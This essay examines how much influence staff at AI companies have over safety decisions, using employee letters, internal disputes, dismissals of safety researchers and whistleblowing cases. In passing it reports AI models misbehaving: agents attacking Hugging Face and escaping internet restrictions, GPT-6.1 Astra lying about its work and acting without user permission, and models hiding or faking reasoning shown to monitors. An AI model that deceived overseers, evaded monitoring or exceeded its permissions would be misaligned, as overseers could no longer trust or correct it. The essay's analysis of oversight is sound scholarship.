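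These shares also understate the support among people with leverage. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Meta's chief scientist. An archived copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, so about 76% gave their names, compared with about half in February. Signing probably felt safer in July, since an Anthropic employee was unlikely to get into trouble for publicly agreeing with the chief executive.

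Measured by preference attainment, staff had little influence on what followed. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down. The training pauses that summer therefore didn't meet any part of their demand, though some of them surely welcomed the pauses. The attack on Hugging Face is also a better explanation for the pauses than staff pressure. OpenAI had shut down and restricted the research model involved, and the day after publication thezvi cited a podcast in which Altman said the company had already partly halted to fix its problems.

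The published demand is also a poor guide to what many signatories wanted. Dür warns that researchers often record a group's strategic position instead of its underlying preferences, and a letter with 1,300 signatories has to be acceptable to all of them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll raised the possibility of an indefinite ban. Another colleague, who signed as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. If Washington built the tools the letter asked for and never used them, the demand would be fully met, but Gao would have got very little of what he wanted. thezvi thinks the organisers were right to ask for less so that more people, and more important people, would sign. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that wants AI development to stop, thought the resulting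 letter played down the danger.

Jacob Coxon also signed the letter. He left Anthropic about six weeks later, so his chief executive's signature on it evidently did not reassure him for long.

### Was the companies' support a concession?

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter Pacing the Frontier, so a sceptic can fairly say that it is useless as evidence of employee pressure. If employees ask for something their leaders already want, the leaders will agree and the letter will look like a success. This objection is strong for Anthropic, which in June had published research arguing that the world lacked the tools to slow such development deliberately.

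The companies also had selfish reasons to agree. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders broadly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals. A government scheme that held every company to the same rules would solve that problem. Executives might therefore have wanted such a letter even if they did not care what staff thought.

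But a leader's endorsement can also be a concession to staff. Most of the signatures were in place by the evening of the first day, so the organisers had presumably been collecting them in private. Leaders who heard that hundreds of their researchers were about to sign had to oppose the letter, ignore it or join it. If they joined because opposing or ignoring it would have angered people they needed, staff had influenced them before the public saw anything, which is another case of an anticipated reaction. Someone who took the endorsement as leadership's starting position would then measure no influence, so the baseline should be what leaders thought before they learned of the letter.

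The June research shows that Anthropic already broadly agreed with the letter. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. Jason Wolfe, a signatory there, wrote that the company had previously said that democratic processes should determine the pace of progress. OpenAI's statement on the letter was more specific. It said that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that OpenAI hoped to help develop the tools to do so. Altman made similar remarks on a podcast the day the letter was published, but he connected them to the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Staff may have shifted OpenAI's position somewhat, but embarrassment over the attack may have too.

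Anthropic had the largest share of signatories and OpenAI the next largest, and both companies endorsed the letter. Meta, where 62 people had signed the archived list, declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. More signatures might have led to more support from executives, but employees are also more willing to sign when they know their leaders approve, which would produce the same ranking. The order of events inside each company would help to separate these explanations. If executives agreed to endorse the letter before most employees had signed, their approval probably encouraged the signatures.

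Even a real concession may matter little. Neither endorsement obliged the company to delay a model or spend money, so influence on such an endorsement should count for less than influence on Google's decision to give up Maven, which meant losing a contract.

Employees did affect the vocabulary leaders used. Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" while working at OpenAI, according to the letter she wrote with Korbak and Balesni after their dismissal. thezvi thinks the statement was easy to sign partly because it said "pacing" rather than "pause" or "slowdown". OpenAI and Anthropic both used the word in their endorsements, and Amodei put it in the title of his September essay. A word that lets cautious people agree in public may help change later decisions, but a measure of preference attainment would not capture this influence because nobody had demanded that leaders use the word.

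### The cases side by side

The table combines these judgements. Its last row is the least certain, because it depends on what each company would have done if nobody had signed.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Threat to join Microsoft, 2023 | Pentagon letter, February 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff | Nearly 5% of Alphabet | Over 90% of OpenAI | About 0.3% of Alphabet and 1% of OpenAI | About 4% of OpenAI, 10% of Anthropic and 2% of Google DeepMind |
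| Seniority | Dozens of senior engineers | Most of the company, including top executives | Mostly unknown | Includes a chief executive and several chief scientists |
| Names | Known inside Google | Many known publicly | About half anonymous | About a quarter anonymous |
| Risk of signing | Moderate | Low while Microsoft's offer stood | Moderate for those who gave their names | Low at OpenAI and Anthropic |
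| Leadership's earlier position | Held the contract | Had dismissed Altman | OpenAI claimed to agree, but its contract was looser | Anthropic largely agreed; OpenAI's view is less clear |
| What changed | Google left Maven and restricted military work until 2025 | Altman returned and most of the board left | OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance; Google later accepted advisory limits | Two companies endorsed the request |
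| Credit due to staff | Large | Large, but not for a safety decision | Small | Small, and hard to separate from agreement |

The number of people who signed a letter was a poor predictor of its effect in these cases. A larger share of OpenAI's staff signed Pacing the Frontier than signed the Pentagon letter, and it had far more senior support, but it is harder to identify anything it changed. The two letters that changed leadership's position most were also the two in which staff and leadership openly disagreed. This is partly because leaders who already mostly agree with a demand have little room to move towards it.

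The risk of signing a letter also affects what leadership can learn from it. An executive who sees 394 names on a letter that the company endorses can't infer that any of the signatories would resign if the company did nothing. In 2018 Google employees criticised the company under their own names and some left, so Google had better reason to expect more departures.

### A wider sample

Four famous letters cannot show how often such letters work, because they are famous partly for their size or success (*selection on the outcome*). Success rates might also vary with the kind of demand. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, for instance, was a demand for protection for people who speak out and did not concern any one release.

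The Collective Action in Tech archive, a public record of protests, petitions, strikes and other collective actions by technology workers, is the obvious place to look for more cases. It covers far more actions than anyone would remember from the headlines. But it includes only actions that someone has reported, and press reports of a protest seldom include what the employer had intended to do beforehand.

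Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, who helped build the archive, studied a decade of activism over AI in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021). They divide a dispute into three steps: workers identify a harm, someone with authority decides what to do about it, and workers respond to the decision. Protests mostly happen at the third step, so an archive of protests will tend to miss objections that management accepts at the second step and objections that workers drop after it.

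Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also distinguish three grounds on which workers claim a say. Some are subject to the system, some want control over what their labour produces, and some know the system better than the people who decide about it. Google's engineers made the second kind of claim when they refused to help build technology for war. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier relied more on the third. A company can agree with a warning based on knowledge and carry on, but engineers who object to the purpose of their work will be satisfied only if the work stops or changes. That could help explain why the July letter was so easy to endorse, although two cases are far too few to test the idea.

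Researchers on American lobbying avoided some of these problems by choosing issues before they knew who had won. As Dür recounts, they asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, then recorded who wanted what on each of the resulting 98 issues. A group's money only weakly predicted its success. A sample of famous lobbying victories might well have hidden this. An equivalent study of AI companies would start with decisions or with randomly chosen employees, and include disagreements that never led to a letter.

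## What internal disputes show

Some disagreements that never lead to a letter still become public through leaks, interviews or lawsuits. They are valuable evidence because they can show people arguing while leadership could still change its mind. But evidence of an argument proves only that people disagreed. To find out whether the disagreement changed anything, a researcher has to work out how leadership reached its decision.

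### Counting wins and tracing causes

Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, *Who Governs?* (1961), compared people's influence by examining decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. For each decision, Dahl recorded who had proposed the option that won, who had blocked someone else's proposal and whose proposals had failed. He counted the first two as successes and the third as defeats, and treated the people with the largest share of all the successes as the most influential.

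Suppose a safety team and its leadership disagree 20 times in a year and the team wins 12 times. By Dahl's count, the team has 60% of the successes. If the team won only disputes over an extra day of testing and lost every dispute over whether to release a model, that figure would greatly overstate its influence. The count also leaves out why each side won. For example, an executive might side with the safety team because of pressure from a regulator.

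Process tracing examines the causes of a decision directly. The researcher lists the rival explanations, works out what documents or testimony each would have left behind, and looks for them. In what political scientists call a *hoop test*, the researcher looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If staff objections stopped a release, for example, someone must have objected before leadership decided. Passing this test proves little, because staff may also have objected to releases that went ahead. A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain otherwise, such as a message in which an executive says the safety team persuaded him to cancel the launch. Failing this test also proves little, since executives seldom write such messages.

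Process tracing is slow and needs access to records, so it suits a few important decisions better than a year's worth of small ones.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Under Dahl's method, this would count as a success for the team's leaders if they had asked for it. But Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%. Jan Leike, who resigned that month, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

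The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, so that the team was due 20. If OpenAI had spread those 20 units evenly over 48 months, the team would have received about 4 in the ten months before its leaders resigned. OpenAI could also have left most of the units until 2026 or 2027, giving the team much less before the resignations, without breaking the promise.

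The refusals fit at least three explanations, so they aren't enough to show which is right. If leadership cared more about products and other research, other teams should have received chips while Superalignment was turned away. If there was a general shortage, other research teams should have had similar trouble getting chips. If leadership planned to deliver the chips later, there should have been a delivery schedule.

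Leike's complaint that products had taken priority supports the first explanation, though he was a party to the dispute. OpenAI could have answered the criticism by publishing a delivery schedule from 2023, and its failure to do so counts somewhat against the third. There may well have been a shortage, but leadership still had to decide which teams would get less. On this evidence, the team probably lost an argument about resources that it had appeared to win. Allocation records for all of OpenAI's research teams would show the extent of the loss.

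A researcher who looked only at the announcement would therefore have scored the dispute wrongly. For promises of money, staff or chips, it makes more sense to measure what the company delivered.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns that "researchers raised during internal testing" (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more often dishonest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

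This may be a success for staff, since leadership had planned a launch and it did not go ahead after researchers reported a problem. But "raised" could mean either that researchers argued against a release leadership wanted, or only that they ran the usual tests and passed on the results.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' objections | Leadership still wanted to release after seeing the results, until researchers talked it out of it | Researchers raised concerns, but leadership's first reaction is unknown |
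| Test rules | OpenAI had set a pass mark before the tests | Jain said the model missed the company's bar |
| Outside pressure | OpenAI would have released a model with the same results in a calmer year | A lawsuit, a Senate hearing and months of bad publicity |
| Commercial reasons | The model was a poor product, or a better one was nearly ready | It was more capable than its predecessor, but OpenAI had other models coming |

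Jain's account mostly supports the second explanation. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. She told CNBC that the bar was "extremely high" for models OpenAI ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Outsiders cannot check whether anyone had written the bar down beforehand. The Journal did not say which two evaluations the model did badly on, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

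Jain also described a trade-off, in remarks that Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* gives in Greek. A model has to stay within its limits, but OpenAI also doesn't want it to give up lazily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Someone had to decide how much overstepping to accept in return for more persistence, which sounds more like making a judgement than applying a rule. Staff such as Jain could have had a lot of influence on that decision.

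OpenAI was also under considerable outside pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Releasing a model that OpenAI's own tests had found to be more deceptive would have helped Florida's case. No regulator is known to have ordered the cancellation, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". But a company can change its plans because it expects a court or regulator to intervene, just as it can because it expects its staff to object.

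Outside pressure can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, when it was already under heavy scrutiny. Something about GPT-6.1 Astra made the difference, and its test results are the obvious candidate. A different model got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, so that incident doesn't directly explain why OpenAI called off this release.

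A commercial motive is less convincing, because the cancellation came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, and Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch. The loss was only partial, though, because OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train later versions from it. Jackson also mentions signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which would have given OpenAI a selfish reason to be careful.

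Leadership most likely stopped this model's release because its test results were bad and a summer of incidents and lawsuits had made them less willing to overlook such results. Researchers supplied the results, but it is unclear whether leadership then needed persuading. If a fixed rule would have stopped the release anyway, researchers' opinions in September made little difference, although whoever had argued for the rule earlier may have had a lot of influence. Release criteria dated before the tests, together with the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, would settle most of this.

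### Anthropic's draft bill

A company's position on legislation can also be a safety decision when the law would determine who may stop a dangerous model. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The draft bill that Wiblin criticised, which Politico obtained in October, would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Under the bill, only a danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or badly hurt, could justify halting a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

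Many critics thought Anthropic's proposal for regulating AI was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. According to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026), that bill would license outside evaluators and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on Sunday 18 October. thezvi reproduces much of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the language on state powers, said it was probably time to revisit the damage thresholds, and said Anthropic was considering how to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. He defended the requirement to go to court, arguing that the power to halt a model could be abused. He also pointed out that the draft let a court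 halt a company's internal use of a model, which thezvi, otherwise scathing, called a big improvement on earlier rules.

Almost nothing is known about the part staff played in this. thezvi said in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that he had published quickly partly so that Anthropic's employees could look into the bill and ask questions. He and Wiblin both clearly hoped for pressure from staff, but neither reported any. Wiblin complained that Anthropic had promoted the bill privately, in a way that made it very hard for insiders to object. If he is right, many employees may have had only a day or two to object, between the leak and Cimino's reply.

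Outside criticism is enough to explain what Cimino promised. People outside the company had made all four of the complaints he replied to that weekend. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, had attacked the limits on state powers and the high bar for halting a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who thought the bill "pretty reasonable" overall, had objected that nobody would license the auditors. The New York politician Alex Bores had asked how anyone could watch the summer's incidents and still propose what Anthropic had drawn up in June. Anthropic's researchers may have said the same things to the policy team, and Cimino may have cared more about their opinion than about Calvin's, but his reply can be explained without assuming either.

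The revised bill would be stronger evidence of staff influence if it contained a change that employees had requested and no outside critic had. That comparison was not yet possible by early November, when Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described an early, private draft that would override some state laws. Critics had won only a promise by then, and the Superalignment team's experience is a reason not to count a promise as influence before the company keeps it.

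The case also shows that "staff" can be too broad a category. Cimino and the colleagues who worked on the draft with him are all employees, and they had a great deal of influence on Anthropic's position, probably more than any safety researcher. If researchers had fought the bill and lost, one group of employees would have beaten another, and a count of wins for staff against leadership would not have recorded that.

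### What Axios heard in November

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. It relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The debates also covered keeping future models for internal use only.

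The sources gave technical reasons for their fear. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat when cheating scores better. Researchers used to catch cheating by reading the reasoning that models wrote out before answering. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Several employees said executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

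OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work.

The report is good evidence of serious disagreement at both companies. Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute, and neither company's reply denied it. The report is much weaker evidence of how common the doubts are. Thirty sources would be about 0.2% of the roughly 16,000 people who work at the two companies, and some of the sources may have been outsiders. They could know what hundreds of colleagues think or mostly know one another.

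The report doesn't establish influence, because it doesn't identify a decision that the doubters changed. The models were still unreleased, but a company may hold back a model because it is unfinished, too expensive to run or still in testing. OpenAI's new requirements and Anthropic's delay are more worth investigating. Employees may have pushed for both, but insurers or customers may have done so too, or the companies may have been responding to the summer's incidents. The spokespeople credited nobody. It would help to know who first proposed Anthropic's delay, when, and whether anyone senior opposed it.

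Preference attainment would help little here, because the employees want different things. Whether executives release the models, keep them internal or stop training, some employees will get what they asked for. The doubters could even win the argument about public release and still face risks from internal use. A model that only the company uses can still escape, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and it may do so while speeding up work on its successor.

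### Leaks, statements and court records

People who have lost an argument have more reason to call a reporter than people who have won it, so leaks tend to make staff look weaker than they are. For example, the people whose requests for chips OpenAI refused had more to complain about than a team that got its chips. People who lose may also be wrong about why they lost. According to Goldman, Daniel Kokotajlo said that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seemed to have been "consolidating power" since November 2023, but admitted he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

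Company statements have the opposite fault of making decisions look more harmonious than they were. Jain's explanation of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision is plausible and detailed, but Jain doesn't say whether anyone at OpenAI wanted to launch anyway. Statements of either kind deserve more trust when they hurt the speaker. OpenAI, for example, gained little by admitting that its new model was more deceptive than the old one.

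A leak and a denial can both be true. The day after its report on unreleased models, Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei responded the same day that he had always favoured human control, and that the story had confused governing the world with automating particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reprints Axios's account of the exchange. Amodei was describing his own views, while the sources were describing their colleagues'. Axios's original story also cited a slide from several years earlier that imagined a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which is weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed in 2026.

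Court records are usually better than either because witnesses testify under oath, opposing lawyers question them, and the parties have to hand over messages not meant for the public. *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which co-founder Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission, has produced some of the most detailed evidence about arguments inside the company.

Emails from September 2017 show Ilya Sutskever and Brockman objecting to a plan for a for-profit company because it could have given Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence. Musk did not get that control, and he left the board early the next year. The objection came before the outcome and was specifically about Musk's control, so it passes the hoop test. But Sutskever and Brockman were founders whom Musk could hardly replace, so their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary researcher could have achieved.

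In an October 2025 deposition about Altman's dismissal in November 2023, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. This is a rare documented case of a complaint inside an AI company leading to a board decision. It doesn't show how much the memo mattered, because the independent directors had concerns of their own and Sutskever, as a director, also had a vote.

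The deposition also shows that sworn evidence can be second-hand. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever said he had believed her account without checking parts of it with the others involved. Both sets of records mainly concern who should control OpenAI. The lawyers were arguing about its mission and structure, so they had less reason to ask for documents that would explain a particular release or show who turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

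## What whistleblowing, leaks and dismissals show

Few disputes at AI companies reach a court, and outsiders more often learn of a safety problem from an employee who reports it. Whether an employee does so depends partly on what the company could do to her afterwards.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing his vested shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The shares were worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. He wrote about his decision on LessWrong, and OpenAI promised to drop the terms after the press picked up the story.

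OpenAI was still using these agreements when the story came out, so former employees and the press probably deserve most of the credit for the change. It meant that employees who left later had less to lose by criticizing the company, though it was not a decision about a model. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been free to speak and never said so. Even so, there is probably less on record about arguments at OpenAI before 2024 than there would have been without the agreements.

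The 13 signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested pay from critics
- to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets
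- not to retaliate against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

Seven of the 13 gave their names. Of those, AIWI lists only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as a current employee.

The first demand has been the most successful, though OpenAI had already conceded it before the letter appeared, and Google's British contracts still contained a lifelong ban on criticism in 2026. California has since required large AI developers to give some of their staff an anonymous internal channel, which partly meets the second. OpenAI said it agreed with the third, without giving anything up. No leading company appears to have accepted the fourth, which would matter most in a serious dispute because an employee usually needs confidential information to prove that a model is dangerous.

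### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

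The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal chat channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

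METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak was also in touch with him, partly through the encrypted messaging app Signal. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. By Balesni's account, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. A week later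 OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

### What each side says

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. On 9 October, the day after the researchers published a letter, it said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (full statement in The Indian Express, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

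The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put nothing in writing. Korbak says the company told him he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it faulted her for opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues. All three deny leaking anything, and so does Greenblatt. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

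OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or whether it found The Information's source. The researchers' letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo and says OpenAI never asked them about it.

Wiblin thought the reasons looked like a pretext because they were weak and different for each person. The difference alone is weak evidence of a pretext, since one investigation of three people could easily find three kinds of violation. Wang's case is harder for OpenAI to explain. She says the email was the only reason she received, yet the spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

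Some evidence also supports OpenAI's side. Pachocki has said publicly that he worries about models becoming harder to monitor, so holding this view was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed, although a chief scientist can say things that a junior colleague might not be able to. OpenAI also had reason to worry about espionage. Weeks earlier, police had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal.

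The leak investigation probably led to the dismissals. It is much harder to tell whether the researchers' campaigning made OpenAI quicker to suspect them or less willing to forgive, because the alleged misconduct and the safety work overlapped, since both involved talking to Greenblatt and METR.

### What the case shows under each account

If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are weak evidence about how much influence safety staff have, because a company can listen carefully to its researchers and still dismiss those who break confidentiality. The events before the dismissals would then be more informative. Balesni could take a proposal about future model designs to a board member and a senior executive, and OpenAI gave METR access for a limited inquiry. But nobody has shown that OpenAI changed a design because of his proposal.

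If the researchers are right, OpenAI retaliated against them for safety work that threatened its plans, and their support from senior people did not protect them once that work became inconvenient. They may still have had influence before then. An executive has little reason to dismiss someone whose objections he can safely ignore, so retaliation can be a sign that an employee was affecting decisions. In the terms of the earlier worked example, leadership would have judged that L, its loss if they left, was smaller than its gain from removing them.

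Balesni has suggested a third possibility. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said part of him hoped it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" after an exhausting summer. If so, OpenAI made a mistake without meaning to silence anyone, and the case would be weak evidence of whose views prevail.

Whichever of these accounts is true, the dismissals could deter colleagues from speaking up, because most of them don't know what the three did and so can't tell what would get them dismissed too. Korbak says former colleagues are afraid. He is a party to the dispute and was repeating what others had told him, but such fear would be reasonable. OpenAI had also dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over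 Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Despite the fear, plenty of sources spoke anonymously to Axios for its November report on unreleased models. Some may have decided that this was safer than an authorised conversation with an auditor.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise on outside assessors?

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from outside auditors. On 12 September Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for such assessments, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.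 The table draws mainly on the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
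| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI therefore let assessors in as promised, but without the employee-like access it had also promised. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking permission and read the company's internal chat. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read that chat and only two seemed free to talk to employees at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships. thezvi, who thought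 all four assessors were good choices, pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

These limits also make the assessors less useful for finding out how much influence staff have. With access to internal chat, an assessor could see who had objected to a release and what leadership planned at the time. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. An employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to speak freely under these rules. Wang said she worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

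The dismissals probably didn't start the retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were already bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to bargain after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak, reacting to the November announcement, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". Although Anthropic offered METR employee-like access in October, it told its staff not to share details of model architectures, which were the subject of the Astra leak.

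Employees deserve little credit for the access that OpenAI did grant. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Altman made his promise after Anthropic had made a similar one, and that OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary AI safety agreement it had signed in September. It also reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 alleged losses of control and a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety. The lawsuit might force OpenAI to hand over records of its safety staff's objections.

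### AIWI's 22 cases

Speaking up may still work, even if it is dangerous. To find out, AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them in a 2026 collection. Six involve people who gave their names, and 16 are anonymous disclosures to journalists. AIWI reports that all six named whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside, and that "some form of company-level change" followed every time.

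Kokotajlo's is one of the six. The others are:

- Frances Haugen, who disclosed documents about the harm done by Facebook's products.
- Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, which Google later abandoned.
- Timnit Gebru, whose research on the risks of AI Google's executives would not let her publish. After Google pushed her out, it changed how it organised its work on responsible AI.
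- Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept it on the market but updated some safety features.
- Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still out of work.

Even if AIWI had chosen the cases at random, six successes out of six would not prove that speaking up always works, because a true success rate of 61% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. But AIWI didn't explain in its announcement how it chose its 22 cases from the 70, and whistleblowers whose companies ignored them are less likely to become well known. If none of the other 64 cases led to change, the success rate among the 70 would be 6/70, or about 9%.

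A modest preference for successful cases would be enough to produce AIWI's result. Suppose that 20% of reports lead to some change, and that a successful report is ten times as likely as a failed one to become famous. The share of famous cases with a change is then

(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 71%.

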